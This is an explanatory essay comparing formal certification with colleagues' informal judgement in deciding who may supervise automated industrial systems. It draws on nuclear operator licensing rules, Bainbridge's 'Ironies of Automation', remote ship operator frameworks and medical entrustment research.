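# Certification and Informal Judgement in Deciding Who May Supervise Automated Systems

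## What it means to qualify someone to supervise an automated system

Power stations, refineries, ships and airliners operate mostly under automatic control, while a person watches the instruments and steps in if something goes wrong. Some organisations decide who may do this job by asking for a certificate, while others rely on the opinion of people who have worked with the candidate. A third approach is to assess the company that runs the plant or the engineers who designed it, instead of the candidate.

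Suppose tonight's operator at a chemical plant has called in sick, and the shift manager must put someone else at the control-room console. Two people are free. One joined the company last year and earned a certificate in the spring by passing a written examination and a set of simulator exercises on this plant's control system. The other has worked at the plant for ten years. He ran it by hand for the first four, before the company automated it, and has watched the automatic controls ever since. Most of the shift would pick him, although nobody has ever examined him and his personnel file contains nothing about the console.

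### The terms

Supervisory control is work in which a person monitors an automated system and intervenes when needed, instead of doing the task by hand. Sheridan and Hennessy (1984), in *Research and Modeling of Supervisory Control Behavior*, a workshop report for the US National Research Council, traced the term to an analogy with managing staff. A manager gives general directions, and the staff turn them into detailed actions and report the results in summary. The report divides the work into five steps: planning, instructing the computer, monitoring what it does, intervening where necessary, and learning from the result to plan better. Its simplest example is a lift operator who sees a passenger coming and presses a button to stop the doors from closing. In most supervisory work, as in this example, the person acts only now and then, and acting takes more thought than dexterity.

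Competence is the ability to do a given job to a required standard, under the conditions in which it must be done. *Why is competence important?*, from Britain's workplace-safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), uses a similar definition and tells employers that the conditions include emergencies, upsets and rare tasks. Competence in this sense is always specific to a job. *Managing competence for safety-related systems* (2007), guidance that HSE issued jointly with two engineering bodies, gives the example of a programmer who writes software for car engines. He may not know how a computer-controlled suspension can fail, and until he does he is not fully competent to write software for one, even though both jobs are in the same industry.

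Certification is a recorded decision, made against written criteria, that a person has shown the required competence. A licence is a certification granted by a public authority, without which the work is unlawful. American nuclear reactors are a clear example. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Operator license requirements* (2026), a person needs a licence from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission to act as a reactor operator. The Commission's *Guidance on Being Operator at the Controls of a Nuclear Power Plant* (1976) describes an older rule that a licensed operator must be at the controls whenever the plant is running. A shift manager therefore could not appoint an unlicensed person as reactor operator, even one with ten years' experience at the plant. A licence from another plant would not be enough, because the Code of Federal Regulations limits each licence to a single facility and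 the controls listed in the licence.

Certification also exists without licensing. For stores of spent nuclear fuel, the Code of Federal Regulations' *Operator requirements* reserve safety-related controls for trained and certified people, or for others working while a certified person directly watches them. (A manager with two half-suitable candidates might notice that this second option lets both of them sit at the console.)

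An endorsement is a recorded addition to a general qualification, and it covers one type of equipment or ship. A deck officer with a general watchkeeping certificate, for example, may still need an endorsement before taking charge of a particular class of vessel.

An authorisation is an organisation's decision that a named person may do a named job, whatever the decision is based on. Each person on tonight's roster has one. An authorisation is an informal judgement when it is based on a manager's or colleague's opinion, with no written criteria and usually no record. The shift manager will have made an informal judgement if he goes along with the rest of the shift.

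Currency, finally, means having practised or been retested recently enough for a qualification still to count. A licensed reactor operator who has not been "actively performing" the job may not simply go back to it. The Code of Federal Regulations defines active performance as holding a post on the shift crew that requires the licence, and carrying out its duties. This measures shifts worked, so an operator could meet the requirement during a year in which nothing went wrong. HSE addresses this problem more directly by recommending refresher training, possibly with reassessment, for tasks that are infrequent, complex or critical to safety.

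### Two distinctions that people run together

The night-shift choice involves two separate questions. One is whether anyone recorded the decision against written criteria, and the other is whether the evidence behind it is a test or past work. All four combinations of answers occur, so describing it as a choice between a certificate and experience mixes up the two questions.

| | Evidence from a test | Evidence from past work |
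|---|---|---|
| **Recorded against written criteria** | A simulator examination with a pass mark and the result on file | A logbook of flying hours, which an assessor checks against a required minimum |
| **Not recorded** | A foreman's oral quiz at the console before the shift starts | "He has been here ten years, he'll be fine" |

People tend to overlook documented experience in this argument, although American safety law has used it for decades. In a letter about hazardous-waste work, OSHA (1991), the federal workplace-safety agency, explained that it doesn't certify anyone itself. Instead, the employer must keep a written document that identifies the employee, the person certifying the employee, and the training or past experience that meets the requirement. OSHA's rule for chemical plants, in the Code of Federal Regulations, contained a similar provision. It requires training before anyone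 operates a newly assigned process, but for people already operating one on 26 May 1992, it let the employer skip initial training and certify in writing that they had the knowledge and skills to do so safely. An experienced operator could therefore be certified without taking a test. The difference between tonight's two candidates is likewise partly a matter of paperwork. If someone had documented the older man's ten years of experience against the criteria for the console, and he had met them, both candidates would hold certificates and only the kind of evidence behind them would differ.

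Writing up an assessment is useful in itself because the assessor has to state which parts of the job the person's experience covers. HSE's 2007 guidance includes a specimen record for a fictional "John Smith", who is being assessed for work on emergency shutdown systems. Smith has designed a lot of control software and can explain how his designs meet the organisation's procedures, but the assessor notes in the last line of the entry that he has no specific expertise in shutdown systems. A colleague vouching for Smith's long experience could easily have left that out.

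A record is only as useful as the criteria it is based on. A pilot's logbook, for example, shows how many hours the pilot has flown but not how well. A foreman who spends ten minutes asking a candidate what he would do if the cooling water failed may learn more than he would from an examination. But nobody can check later what the foreman asked, or whether he asked the next candidate the same thing.

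### Why supervising differs from operating by hand

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) makes the classic argument that supervising a plant is a different job from running one, and in some ways a harder one. If supervising were just an easier version of running a plant, anyone who had run one well could supervise one, and the choice of evidence for someone's ability to supervise would matter less.

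Bainbridge described a designer who regards people as unreliable, automates as much of the work as possible, and leaves the operator with whatever proved too difficult to automate. The operator's remaining job is to watch the automatic system and, when it fails, take over or call someone more experienced.

Taking over from an automated system requires manual skill. Earlier studies found that when experienced operators moved a process from one steady level to another, they made few adjustments and it settled quickly, while novices made it swing back and forth around the target. This skill, especially its timing, fades without use, so operators who were once experienced may lose it after years of monitoring. If they make the process swing, they will also struggle to tell whether the readings reflect the original fault or their own corrections. They need more skill than usual because the plant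 is already behaving abnormally when they take over.

Knowledge of the process also fades when people rarely use it. Bainbridge gave the example of a school subject that her readers had passed an exam in and not thought about since. She argued that people develop a working knowledge of a plant only by applying what they know and seeing whether it was right, and that they understand and remember little from classroom teaching without practical exercises. She also worried that the first supervisors of an automated plant, who are former manual operators, rely on skills that their successors will never have the chance to acquire.

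A supervisor also needs to know what the plant is doing at this moment. Manual operators, she noted, might come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before taking over, to get a feel for the process. A supervisor responding to a sudden alarm has not had that time. Johnsen and Park (2025), in *Meaningful human control in digitalization, automation/AI, and remote oversight*, estimate that it takes roughly two to ten minutes to grasp an unexpected situation. That range is a rule of thumb. The two-minute figure comes mainly from how long two very experienced pilots took to decide what to do after birds disabled their airliner's engines over New York, and the ten-minute figure comes from a guideline on how many urgent alarms an operator can handle in an hour.

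Bainbridge thought it close to impossible for a person to monitor an automated system effectively. Laboratory studies of vigilance had found that even highly motivated people cannot keep up effective visual attention for more than about half an hour when very little happens. Alarms can replace this watching, but someone must then notice when an alarm fails. Making operators keep a log does not solve the problem, since people can write down numbers without taking them in. Operators also monitor a system less well when it has worked for so long that they expect it to keep working, an effect that later researchers named automation complacency. Companies install automatic controls because they do the job better than the operator, so the operator cannot check their decisions as they happen and can at most judge whether the results look acceptable.

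Her remedies were practice by hand for a short period in every shift or, failing that, practice on a simulator. She acknowledged that nobody can simulate a fault that nobody has thought of, so training has to teach general strategies for working out what is wrong. Written procedures have the same limit, and she found it odd to train operators to follow instructions and then rely on them to supply the intelligence that the instructions lack. Hollnagel and Dekker (2024), in *The ironies of 'human factors'*, go much further, arguing that procedures describe work as somebody imagined it, that real work always differs, and that operators fill the gap by improvising. On that view, an assessment that rewards only compliance may train operators out of the improvisation that the plant will need.

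In her paper, Bainbridge reasons from other people's findings and from plants she knew of, including one where managers had to be present on the night shift because the operators otherwise switched the process to manual. She reports no experiment of her own. Her reasoning has lasted well. Strauch, who had retired from the US National Transportation Safety Board, judged the problems still unresolved more than three decades later in *Ironies of Automation*, a retrospective that borrows her title. He also pointed to an experiment by Wickens and Kessel in which people detected failures better when controlling a system by hand than when monitoring an automated one. Bainbridge was less worried about plants where alarms are frequent, because operators there get plenty of practice as part of normal work. Her argument applies most strongly to plants that hardly ever fail, and she concluded that these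 may need the greatest investment in training.

Both of tonight's candidates have gaps in their experience. The certificate holder's knowledge is recent, but it comes from a classroom and from faults that somebody chose to put in the simulator. Her colleague learned the process by controlling it, which Bainbridge thought was necessary, but he then went six years without doing so. It would be useful to know which of them has recently brought this plant, or a good simulation of it, back from a fault they did not expect. Neither a bare pass on her certificate nor his length of service shows this.

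### Three positions

People who accept most of Bainbridge's argument still draw different conclusions about who should decide, and on what basis.

- **Documented certification:** nobody should supervise an automated system until an assessor has recorded, against written criteria, that the person can do the job, including the parts of it that rarely arise.
- **Judgement by people who know the operator:** managers and colleagues who have watched someone work for years know things about that person that no examination brings out, so their opinion should carry the decision.
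- **Responsibility of the organisation or the design:** the company and its engineers determine how hard the supervisor's job is and how much practice the supervisor gets, so the duty to make supervision safe belongs to them, whoever is at the console.

In practice the positions overlap. The American reactor rules of 2026 keep the operator's licence, but for one class of "generally licensed" operators the Code of Federal Regulations requires the plant's owner to run the training and examinations and report the operators' names each year. When a reactor varies its output to follow demand on the grid, the Code allows either a licensed operator or an automatic system to be the safeguard that can reject an unsafe demand.

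The positions disagree on two points. The first is what predicts good supervision. An examination result, years in the job and a manager's opinion are all possible predictors, but differences between people may matter less than the design of the alarms. This has to be measured, which is hard for a reason that follows from Bainbridge's argument. The moments that separate a good supervisor from a poor one are rare, and an uneventful shift looks much the same under either. A manager's opinion has a further weakness. HSE pointed out in 2007 that, because companies restructure often and staff move between them, employers can no longer assume that managers have known their people for long.

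People may also disagree about what a missing training record shows after an accident. Business & Legal Reports' *29 CFR 1910 General Industry Training Requirements Outline*, a guide for American employers, warns that one of an investigator's first questions will be whether the injured employee had training for the job. Suppose the shift manager chooses an operator with ten years' experience but no training record, a valve sticks, and he fails to save the batch. An advocate of certification will take the missing record as a sign that nobody ever established whether he could do the work. His colleagues will call it a filing gap and insist that he would have passed any test the company set. Someone who holds the organisation responsible will care more about how many other people the company has put at that console without checking their ability. If OSHA's hazardous-waste rule had covered the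 work, the lack of the document alone would have put the employer in breach, however good the operator was.

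## The case for documented certification

Advocates of certification want to establish whether people can do the job before they start it, so that nobody has to argue about a missing training record after an accident. They want each organisation to work out what the job involves, test each candidate on it, record the result and repeat the test at intervals. Licensing for nuclear reactor operators in the United States includes all these steps.

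### The American reactor licence

*Part 55—Operators' Licenses* (2026), published in eCFR, the US government's online edition of the Code of Federal Regulations, sets rules for ordinary and senior operator's licences. The holder of a senior licence may also direct other operators.

The training and examinations are based largely on an analysis of the job. The company that runs the plant studies what its licensed operators do and lists what a trainee must be able to do by the end of the course. It designs the course around that list, checks that trainees have mastered it, and revises the course after seeing how they perform on shift. The examinations draw on the same analysis, as well as on the plant's safety report, procedures and reports of past incidents.

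Before applying, a trainee must carry out at least five significant control manipulations that change the reactor's power or reactivity (roughly, whether the chain reaction is growing or shrinking). The trainee can do this on the reactor itself or on a simulator of the plant. The employer then certifies the training, confirms that it needs the operator, and asks the Commission to arrange the examinations.

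The written examination samples 14 subjects, from reactor physics to emergency procedures. One covers the control and safety systems, including how they fail and which of their functions are automatic. Senior operators face seven more subjects, including judging the state of the plant and choosing the right procedure. The operating test combines a walk through the plant with exercises, usually on a simulator, and samples 13 tasks. Candidates may have to read and respond to alarms, handle the controls in an emergency, or show that they can work as part of a control-room team.

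Part 55 has demanding rules for the simulator. A "plant-referenced" simulator copies the control room of one plant and uses that plant's procedures. The company must keep testing it against the plant's actual or predicted behaviour and correct any differences. If trainees use it for their five control manipulations, its model of the reactor must also match the most recent load of fuel.

The regulation refers examiners to a separate manual, NUREG-1021, for the criteria and sets no numerical pass mark itself. Someone who fails may apply again after two months, with a statement from the employer about the extra training since then. The wait is six months after a second failure and two years after each later one.

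Passing earns a licence for one plant, which the operator then has to keep up. eCFR's *Subpart F—Licenses* (2026) contains these limits for power reactors:

| Requirement | Interval or limit |
|---|---|
| Time on shift | At least seven 8-hour or five 12-hour shifts every calendar quarter |
| Return to duty after too few shifts | 40 hours on shift under a licensed operator's direction, including a full plant tour and shift handovers |
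| Operating test | Every year |
| Written retest | Part of a requalification programme that lasts at most 24 months |
| Medical examination | Every two years |
| Expiry | Six years after issue, or sooner if the holder leaves the company or no longer needs the licence |

The standard requalification programme also lists events that operators must practise, at the plant or on a simulator. They practise losses of coolant, electrical power and feedwater every year. They practise the failure of an automatic control system that affects reactivity only every two years, although it is the event on the list closest to the central problem of supervisory control. A company may replace the list with a programme based on its own job analysis if the Commission approves.

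An operator who fails a retest may have to complete more training before returning to duty. The Commission can also suspend or revoke a licence, for example if the operator lied in the application, broke the licence's conditions, or behaved in a way the Commission considers a hazard to safe operation.

Even under Part 55, the Commission may waive the written examination, the operating test or both for someone with extensive operating experience at a comparable plant within the past two years. The applicant must have worked there competently and safely and have learned the new plant's procedures. A certificate from the previous employer can prove past performance if it describes the applicant's duties and responsibility and gives the approximate hours at the controls. A reactor operator with as much experience as the ten-year man on the night shift might qualify this way, but only if the employer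 put those years in writing.

### Aircraft and remotely operated ships

Airline pilots work under a similar scheme. To captain a large jet, a pilot needs both a licence and a type rating, an endorsement for that type of aircraft that requires specific training and a test. The type rating remains useful if the pilot moves to another airline that flies the same type, whereas a reactor operator who changes plants needs a new licence. This difference makes sense because a manufacturer may build hundreds of nearly identical aircraft, while reactor control rooms vary from plant to plant.

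Supervising ships from shore is a much newer job. The operator sits in a remote operation centre, watches the vessel through cameras and other sensors, and controls it over a data link. In 2025 the British government published the *Remote Operator Training and Certification Framework*, a set of competence tables for this work, and the European Maritime Safety Agency has commissioned its own. The International Maritime Organization, the UN agency that sets shipping rules, has been aiming for a voluntary code for autonomous ships in 2026 and a mandatory one in force by 2032.

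Each row of the British tables gives something the operator must know or be able to do, the acceptable ways of proving it, and the criteria for passing. In one row of the table for operators on watch, the candidate must be able to explain the operator's responsibility to intervene in automated functions. The assessor examines evidence from "one or more" of four sources: an approved training programme, approved simulator training, approved practical training and an examination. To pass, the candidate must correctly explain what an automated system can and cannot do, and correctly recognise when someone needs to intervene.

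These criteria describe a good supervisor reasonably well, but the evidence could fall far short of them. A candidate who can explain a system's limits on paper may still not recognise when it needs help on a real watch, where the signs may be faint and may follow many uneventful hours. Since one kind of evidence is enough, a candidate could satisfy both criteria in an examination without ever facing a failing system, even on a simulator. The row also specifies no score, minimum number of scenarios or time limit, so two assessors could follow it faithfully and pass very different people.

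The row on the manual override has a similar gap. An operator on watch must explain what the override does and identify situations that call for it, but need not show that they can use it. Elsewhere, the table does require action, such as responding to alarms and putting the vessel into a safe state.

A second table, also titled *Remote Operator Training and Certification Framework*, covers operators with management responsibility and comes closer to the real task. Candidates must act when they detect that an automatic control system has exceeded safe limits, and the criterion is that the vessel stays within its safe operating limits. But any one of the same four kinds of evidence is again enough. For failures of the centre's own equipment, approved experience in service also counts as evidence.

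### What advocates expect from a certificate

A written standard lets different managers assess candidates against the same job requirements. Without it, one manager may pick the operator who stays calm and another the operator who reacts fastest, and both will say they chose the best person. The standard also applies equally to new and long-serving staff. This matters more where managers have not known their staff for long, which HSE considers increasingly common.

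Advocates also want the assessor to be independent of the roster, and so under no pressure to fill a shift. A shift manager who is one operator short and refuses a candidate must immediately bring someone in on overtime, reduce output or shut the plant down. If he accepts a weak candidate, probably nothing will go wrong, because most nights are uneventful. He therefore has a reason to think well of whoever is available, and each quiet night will seem to confirm his opinion.

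The reactor licence provides less independence than this argument suggests. Part 55 lets the company write, supervise and mark its own candidates' written examination, and write their operating test. The Commission must approve both in advance and can take over the whole process. The company can also run the retests for licensed operators, and the Commission may accept the company's statement that they passed. When a licence is renewed, a certificate from the company can serve as the evidence that the operator has worked safely.

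Much of the assessor's independence therefore comes from assessing operators before there is a shift to fill. When somebody calls in sick, the company has already examined the available operators, using criteria it did not write and exam papers the Commission approved. This protects the plant against a manager who is desperate to fill a seat that night, but less so against a company that has trained too few people and needs all of them to pass.

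A certification rule also gives the manager a reason to refuse. He can point to the rule instead of telling a respected colleague that he doubts him, or persuading his own boss that the doubt justifies losing a night's production. Such a rule can be hard to get around. Under the reactor rules on lapsed practice, an operator who has worked too few shifts must complete 40 hours under direction before returning, which is impossible in one night. The company certifies those hours itself, so it could cheat. But the regulation requires it to give the Commission complete and accurate information, and a false certificate would leave evidence for an inspector to find.

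However, if the company has no spare licensed operators, refusing may mean longer shifts for the licensed operators it has, and a tired licensed operator is not obviously safer than a rested unlicensed one. Advocates of certification can fairly reply that companies know their staff will sometimes fall ill and should license enough people to cover for them. But an individual operator's certificate cannot guarantee that the company has done this.

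Colleagues may find it awkward to tell a man with ten years' service that his skills may have faded while he watched the automatic controls. If certificates have a fixed expiry date, everyone's skills come up for review, so nobody is singled out. Under the reactor rules, the older candidate on the night shift would have taken about six annual operating tests since his plant became automatic.

Finally, certification leaves a record of how an operator performed. A reactor company must keep copies of its requalification exams, the operators' answers, their test results and details of any extra training they received in weak areas. An investigator can therefore see what an operator had to do and where she struggled, as well as whether she passed. The company need only keep these records until the operator's licence is renewed, so they may not show a decline over a whole career.

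### Standards that lag behind the equipment

Critics of certification object that equipment changes faster than the written standards for operating it. The reactor rules give them some support. Much of Part 55 dates from 1987, with later amendments, and the Commission is now revising it. In February 2026, slides for NRC's *The Future of Operator Licensing* (2026) gave 22 April as the estimated date for a proposal. It arrived in September. gHale (2026), in *Nuclear Reactor Regulation Overhaul Proposed*, reported for the trade site ISSSource that the changes would add flexibility in licensing control-room staff, along with many other reforms. According to Nuclear Innovation Alliance's *Expected NRC Executive Order 14300 Rulemaking Timeline* (2026), the final rule is due on 31 March 2027. That would be more than a year after the slides, even though a presidential order is driving the revision.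 (A separate rule, published in March 2026, drops individual licences at some reactors altogether.)

Advocates can reply that companies don't have to wait for the regulator to work out the details. The examinations draw on each company's own job analysis, so a company that installs a new control system can analyse the changed job and train and test its operators on it. The requalification rules in the eCFR also require operators to know about changes to the plant's design and procedures.

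This works only if somebody already understands how the new equipment fails. Reactor operators have a list of events to practise, but they skip any that do not apply to their plant's design, so a new kind of reactor can only shorten the list. The people who write the job analysis have to identify any new failures, and they will have few incident reports to learn from when the equipment is new.

Endorsements are another answer. If a pilot needs a new rating for each type of aircraft, nobody can carry an old qualification over to a very different machine. But somebody has to decide how different a machine must be to count as a new type. That is easy when an airline replaces a propeller aircraft with a large jet, but much harder when a software update changes the conditions in which an autopilot hands back control and leaves every switch where it was. The British tables require remote operators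 to record software versions and follow update procedures. This helps a centre track changes, but an operator could do both correctly without understanding how the new version behaves.

A standard written in general terms goes out of date more slowly. A criterion about "automated or autonomous systems", as in the British tables, will still apply to equipment that nobody has built yet. But such a criterion gives the assessor very little guidance on what to ask. The assessor must rely on personal knowledge for the rest, which brings back some of the informal judgement that advocates of certification wanted to replace.

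### Training for the examination

The other common objection is that companies will train candidates to pass the examination instead of to do the job. Part 55 makes this possible because it lists the subjects and tasks to be tested, and the company that trains the candidates may also set their written examination. Its training department could drill them on whatever earns marks, and they would then pass without the understanding that the examination was supposed to test.

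The scheme has some protection against this. Each examination takes a representative sample from the whole list, so a trainer who does not know which items will come up has to cover all of them. The regulation also forbids anything that would compromise the fairness or consistency of a test, even unintentionally. Simulator exercises help as well, since memorised answers are of limited use for bringing a malfunctioning reactor under control, and training for a realistic enough exercise also prepares candidates for the job.

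A simulator cannot match the plant in every respect. It has to reproduce the plant's response only to conditions its designers built in, which leaves out the unforeseen faults that worried Bainbridge. When trainees use a simulator for their five control manipulations, the exercise must also follow the approved scenario exactly. This makes results comparable between candidates, but events in a real emergency may not follow a script.

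Candidates meet many of the British criteria by following a procedure, for instance when operating an emergency stop or dealing with a steering failure. Hollnagel and Dekker's complaint about procedures applies here, because a candidate who follows the procedure exactly will pass even if it does not suit the failure. Criteria based on the result are better in this respect. For example, when operators transfer control of a vessel between two centres, one criterion is that they keep control of its systems throughout.

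A candidate in an operating test also knows that something is about to go wrong, so she will watch the instruments closely and may do very well. Her result is weak evidence of how soon she would notice a drifting reading at four in the morning, after the automatic system had worked perfectly for months. None of the 13 tasks in the reactor test is specifically about staying attentive when nothing happens. Annual retesting keeps her practised at dealing with faults, but each time she is again waiting for a fault that she knows will come.

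Introducing a fault without warning, late in a long and dull simulator session, would test monitoring better, but it would take far more simulator time for each candidate. The standard reactor programme relies partly on supervisors or training staff instead. They must systematically observe and evaluate operators, including how they respond to real abnormal events, and put the results on file. This is still a written assessment, but it depends on the opinion of people who have watched the operator at work.

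## The case for judgement by people who know the operator

Some people think an organisation should rely mainly on what colleagues have seen of an operator, rather than use it only to supplement examinations, as the American reactor programme does. To choose between the two candidates for the night shift, they would ask the candidates' co-workers and take the answer seriously even if nobody could fully explain it.

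### What colleagues know

Much of what a skilled worker knows is tacit, meaning she can use it but cannot fully put it into words. Kahneman and Klein (2009), in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*, describe nurses in a neonatal intensive care unit who could tell that a baby was developing a life-threatening infection before blood tests came back positive. The nurses could not at first tell researchers how they knew. Some of the signs they relied on were not yet in the medical or nursing literature, and a few were the opposite of the signs of infection in adults. An examiner working from the textbooks could not have tested for the unpublished signs, and might have marked a nurse down for mentioning one.

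The researchers identified the signs by taking the nurses through particular cases, and their work led to a training course for new nurses. Advocates of certification could fairly say that control rooms should be studied in the same way. But this takes a research project, and the researchers have to know which workers to study. Klein and others who study experts in the field usually find them by asking their peers. In the fire service, for example, a captain counts as an expert if colleagues say that a fire would have spread less had he been there instead of someone else. Kahneman and Klein think such opinions can separate a highly competent commander from an equally experienced but mediocre one. If that is also true of control rooms, a manager learns more about an operator by asking others on the shift than by counting years of service.

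Colleagues also see far more of a person than an examiner does. An examiner watches a candidate for an hour or so, when she knows she has to do well, while her colleagues have worked with her for months, including on nights when she was tired and expected nothing to happen. They know whether she reads the handover notes, whether she owns up to mistakes such as silencing the wrong alarm, and whether she rings the duty engineer at three in the morning or waits to see if the problem clears.

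Advocates of judgement have another argument when a system is new, because nobody has yet tested a standard for it. Kahneman and Klein list what an organisation needs before it can replace human judgement with a statistical formula. It must be confident that it is measuring the right things, have a reliable measure of success and a body of similar past cases, and expect conditions to stay much the same. An examination needs most of this too if its pass mark is to predict anything. A centre that began supervising ships from shore last year has hardly any past cases, and nobody can yet know which entries in the British competence tables predict who will keep a good watch. The best evidence available may come from the engineers who set up the system and watched each operator learn it.

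### An engineer's doubts about certificates

Mirek Generowicz is an engineer in functional safety, the field that deals with automatic systems that shut down or otherwise protect a plant when something goes wrong. He holds one of the field's senior certificates. In *How can we make better use of Competency Based Assessment*, Generowicz (2013) compared the main certificates and concluded that none of them was the best measure of competence.

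He thought the certificates essentially show training and knowledge, though he did not consider them easy or badly run. One requires at least 80% in an examination with a reputation for difficulty. Another typically involves a three-day course and an examination on the fourth day, and is open only to engineers with at least three years' experience in the field. An examiner can test whether an engineer understands the standards and can calculate how likely a protective system is to fail when needed. But it is not practical to test whether the engineer can judge how far to trust the failure data in that calculation, work out how a modification will affect safety, or lead a team. The International Society of Automation, which issues one set of certificates, describes them as recognition of education only.

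Generowicz supports the claim that work is better evidence than an examination, but not the practice of relying on managers' unrecorded impressions. In his own company, engineers claim particular skills against written criteria adapted from a guide that HSE helped to publish. An experienced assessor then checks each claim against evidence from the engineer's work, usually documents the engineer has produced, though the assessor may also observe the engineer or ask other people. The evidence has to be relevant, reasonably recent and verifiably the engineer's own. Project managers use the results to assign work, and anyone who still needs supervision may not sign it off as approved. Generowicz also warns against standards that depend too heavily on the assessor's personal judgement.

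His evidence is his own company's experience since 2004, and he does not compare how engineers performed under different schemes. His method also suits engineers better than operators, because engineers produce specifications, calculations and test plans that an assessor can reread years later. An operator's log of a quiet night records no events, so evidence about the operator has to come largely from what other people saw and remember.

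### Entrustment in medical training

Hospitals have a lot of practice at turning such memories into decisions, because senior doctors have to decide when each trainee may start treating patients alone. Entrustment is a supervisor's decision to let a trainee do a task with a stated degree of supervision. Many training programmes now organise these decisions with a method that Olle ten Cate, a Dutch specialist in medical education, introduced in 2005.

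The programme begins by defining the task. Ten Cate, Chen and colleagues (2015), in *Curriculum development for the workplace using entrustable professional activities*, define an entrustable professional activity as a unit of professional practice that a supervisor can entrust to someone competent enough to do it. Each activity calls for several abilities at once. *Formal Versus Informal Judgments* (van Loon, Teunissen and colleagues, 2018) is a study of Dutch training in obstetrics and gynaecology, which has 74 of these activities, including performing a caesarean section and giving a patient bad news. At the chemical plant, one activity might be running the control room alone at night.

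The supervisor then considers whether to trust this trainee with this task. *When to trust our learners?*, a study of clinical teachers, groups what they look for into ability, reliability, integrity, humility and adequate exposure to the work. Integrity includes giving an honest account of what one did, and humility includes knowing one's limits and asking for help. Both matter in a control room. Bainbridge's operator may have to call someone more experienced, which only helps if he realises in time that he cannot handle the problem himself. An ordinary examination tests this poorly, since candidates earn marks for knowing the answer and few for saying that they would call for help.

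Supervision then decreases in stages, usually five. The trainee starts by watching. Next she does the task with the supervisor in the room, and after that with the supervisor elsewhere but able to arrive within minutes. At the fourth stage she works alone and reports afterwards, and at the fifth she supervises other trainees. The supervisor takes a small risk at each stage and sees how the trainee copes before taking a larger one. A trainee can be at different stages for different tasks, so she might deliver babies alone but still need someone beside her for a caesarean.

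A plant could copy most of this. A new operator would watch the console, then run it with a colleague in the next chair, then run it with the colleague elsewhere on site, and finally run it alone at night. But a trainee surgeon performs surgery at every stage after the first, while a trainee operator could finish them all without the automatic controls ever failing.

### Decisions for one shift and decisions that last

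Van Enk and ten Cate (2020), in *"Languaging" tacit judgment in formal postgraduate assessment*, distinguish two kinds of entrustment, one of which covers a single task on a single occasion. A surgeon deciding whether to let a trainee close a wound this afternoon considers how good she seems, how risky the case is and how urgent the task is. His decision sets no precedent. Often nobody records it, and any record may be a single tick on a scale that runs from "I had to do" to "I did not need to be there". Van Enk and ten Cate point out that a supervisor who ticks "I did not need to be there" after a quiet night shift may be rationalising with hindsight, because he may not have been needed more because the night was quiet than because the trainee was skilled. On a reliable automated plant, supervisors would give the same tick after nearly every night, because nearly every night is quiet.

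A committee can instead decide that from now on the trainee may do the task with less supervision, or none. In Dutch paediatric training, every supervisor fills in an electronic form before the committee meets. The members then discuss where their assessments differ and must reach a consensus. Dutch teaching hospitals also keep a file on each trainee that contains observed cases, feedback from colleagues, test results and earlier decisions.

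This shows that people can document a judgement without turning it into an examination. Test results are only part of the file, and the committee can still give great weight to what its members have seen at work. If the committee applies written criteria, its decision is a certification based largely on past work, like the documented experience that OSHA accepts. The strongest case for judgement therefore rests only on the claim that months of observation by colleagues are better evidence than a test, and does not require opinions to go unrecorded.

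Doctors still rely on informal judgement even where they have made formal entrustment decisions for years. Van Loon and colleagues surveyed the directors of Dutch obstetrics and gynaecology programmes about a decade after formal entrustment began there. Of the 54 who replied, 53 were positive about it, but only 22 agreed that a trainee entrusted with every activity on the list was a competent gynaecologist. When asked to choose the three most important factors in letting a trainee work alone, 44 included colleagues' experience with the trainee and 32 included the number of documented assessments.

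The researchers also interviewed 12 senior doctors, who said they often decided informally, partly because they could change their minds the next day. One described trainees who were entrusted on paper although everyone still thought they could not be left fully responsible for a patient. Advocates of judgement can take this as a sign that colleagues notice things missing from the record, but it could equally mean that senior doctors overrule the record without having to give a reason. The study cannot settle this because it reports doctors' opinions, not how their trainees' patients fared.

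### When to trust an expert's intuition

Kahneman and Klein set out conditions that help to decide whose judgement deserves this much weight. Kahneman had spent much of his career showing how often intuition goes wrong, and Klein had spent much of his studying people with excellent intuition, but they mostly agreed, which they had not expected. They concluded that intuition becomes skilled only in a regular environment, with reliable signs of what is happening or about to happen. The person must also have learned those signs through long practice with quick and clear feedback. Fire commanders and nurses can meet both conditions, but people who predict the price of individual shares cannot, however long they have practised.

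Confidence is a poor substitute for these conditions. As a young psychologist in the Israeli army, Kahneman assessed candidates for officer training and felt sure he could tell how each would turn out. Reports from the training school showed that his assessments were almost worthless as predictions, yet he went on feeling just as sure. Kahneman and Klein also cite Shanteau's review of which professions develop expertise through experience. Test pilots were among those who did well, but personnel selectors were among those who did badly, and a manager choosing an operator is selecting personnel.

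A manager's opinion of how someone handles routine work can still meet both conditions, because she sees many handovers, start-ups and changes of output, and usually finds out within hours whether the operator did them properly. But the automation may fail only once every few years, quite possibly on somebody else's shift, so she has almost no chance to learn which signs predict a good response. Kahneman and Klein call this unevenness "fractionated expertise". Professionals are often skilled at one part of a job and unskilled at another, and neither they nor the people watching them can easily tell where the skill ends.

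Feedback can also mislead. Kahneman and Klein repeat the story of an early twentieth-century physician who had hunches about which patients would soon develop typhoid. He checked by feeling their tongues without washing his hands between patients, and so made his predictions come true. A manager could similarly make a prediction come true by giving a favourite operator the quiet shifts and sending help early on the difficult ones. The operator's clean record would then seem to confirm the manager's judgement.

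The older candidate's colleagues have better evidence than this, because they repeatedly saw him correct the plant by hand and saw at once whether it settled. But that evidence is six years old and concerns skills that Bainbridge expected to fade.

Advocates of judgement can respond by giving colleagues more to observe. If operators ran the plant by hand for a short time each shift, as Bainbridge suggested, or dealt with unannounced faults on a simulator, the people beside them could judge how well they handled the plant and its faults. This would make the judgement better but also more like a test.

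The same conditions weaken the argument about new systems. If a system is too new for anyone to have tested a standard, it is probably also too new for anyone to have learned what a good operator of it looks like. The engineers who set it up may still know more than an examiner, but they should not be very confident. They can at least look for the ability to recognise an unfamiliar situation, which may carry over from older equipment. Kahneman and Klein regard this ability as a mark of genuine expertise, and colleagues may see in routine work whether someone questions an odd reading or explains it away.

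### Favouritism, staffing and managers who leave

A manager who decides by opinion can favour people she likes. In *Subjectivity in Entrustment Decision-Making in the Clinical Workplace*, Kleijer, Pool and colleagues (2026) try to separate the legitimate part of a subjective judgement from bias. A supervisor who senses that a trainee is careless may be right even if she cannot fully explain why, but one who marks him down for his appearance or because of a rumour is using information unrelated to the work. The two are hard to separate in practice. Kleijer and colleagues cite an experiment in which examiners scored a trainee from several credible sources, then changed the score after hearing one anecdote.

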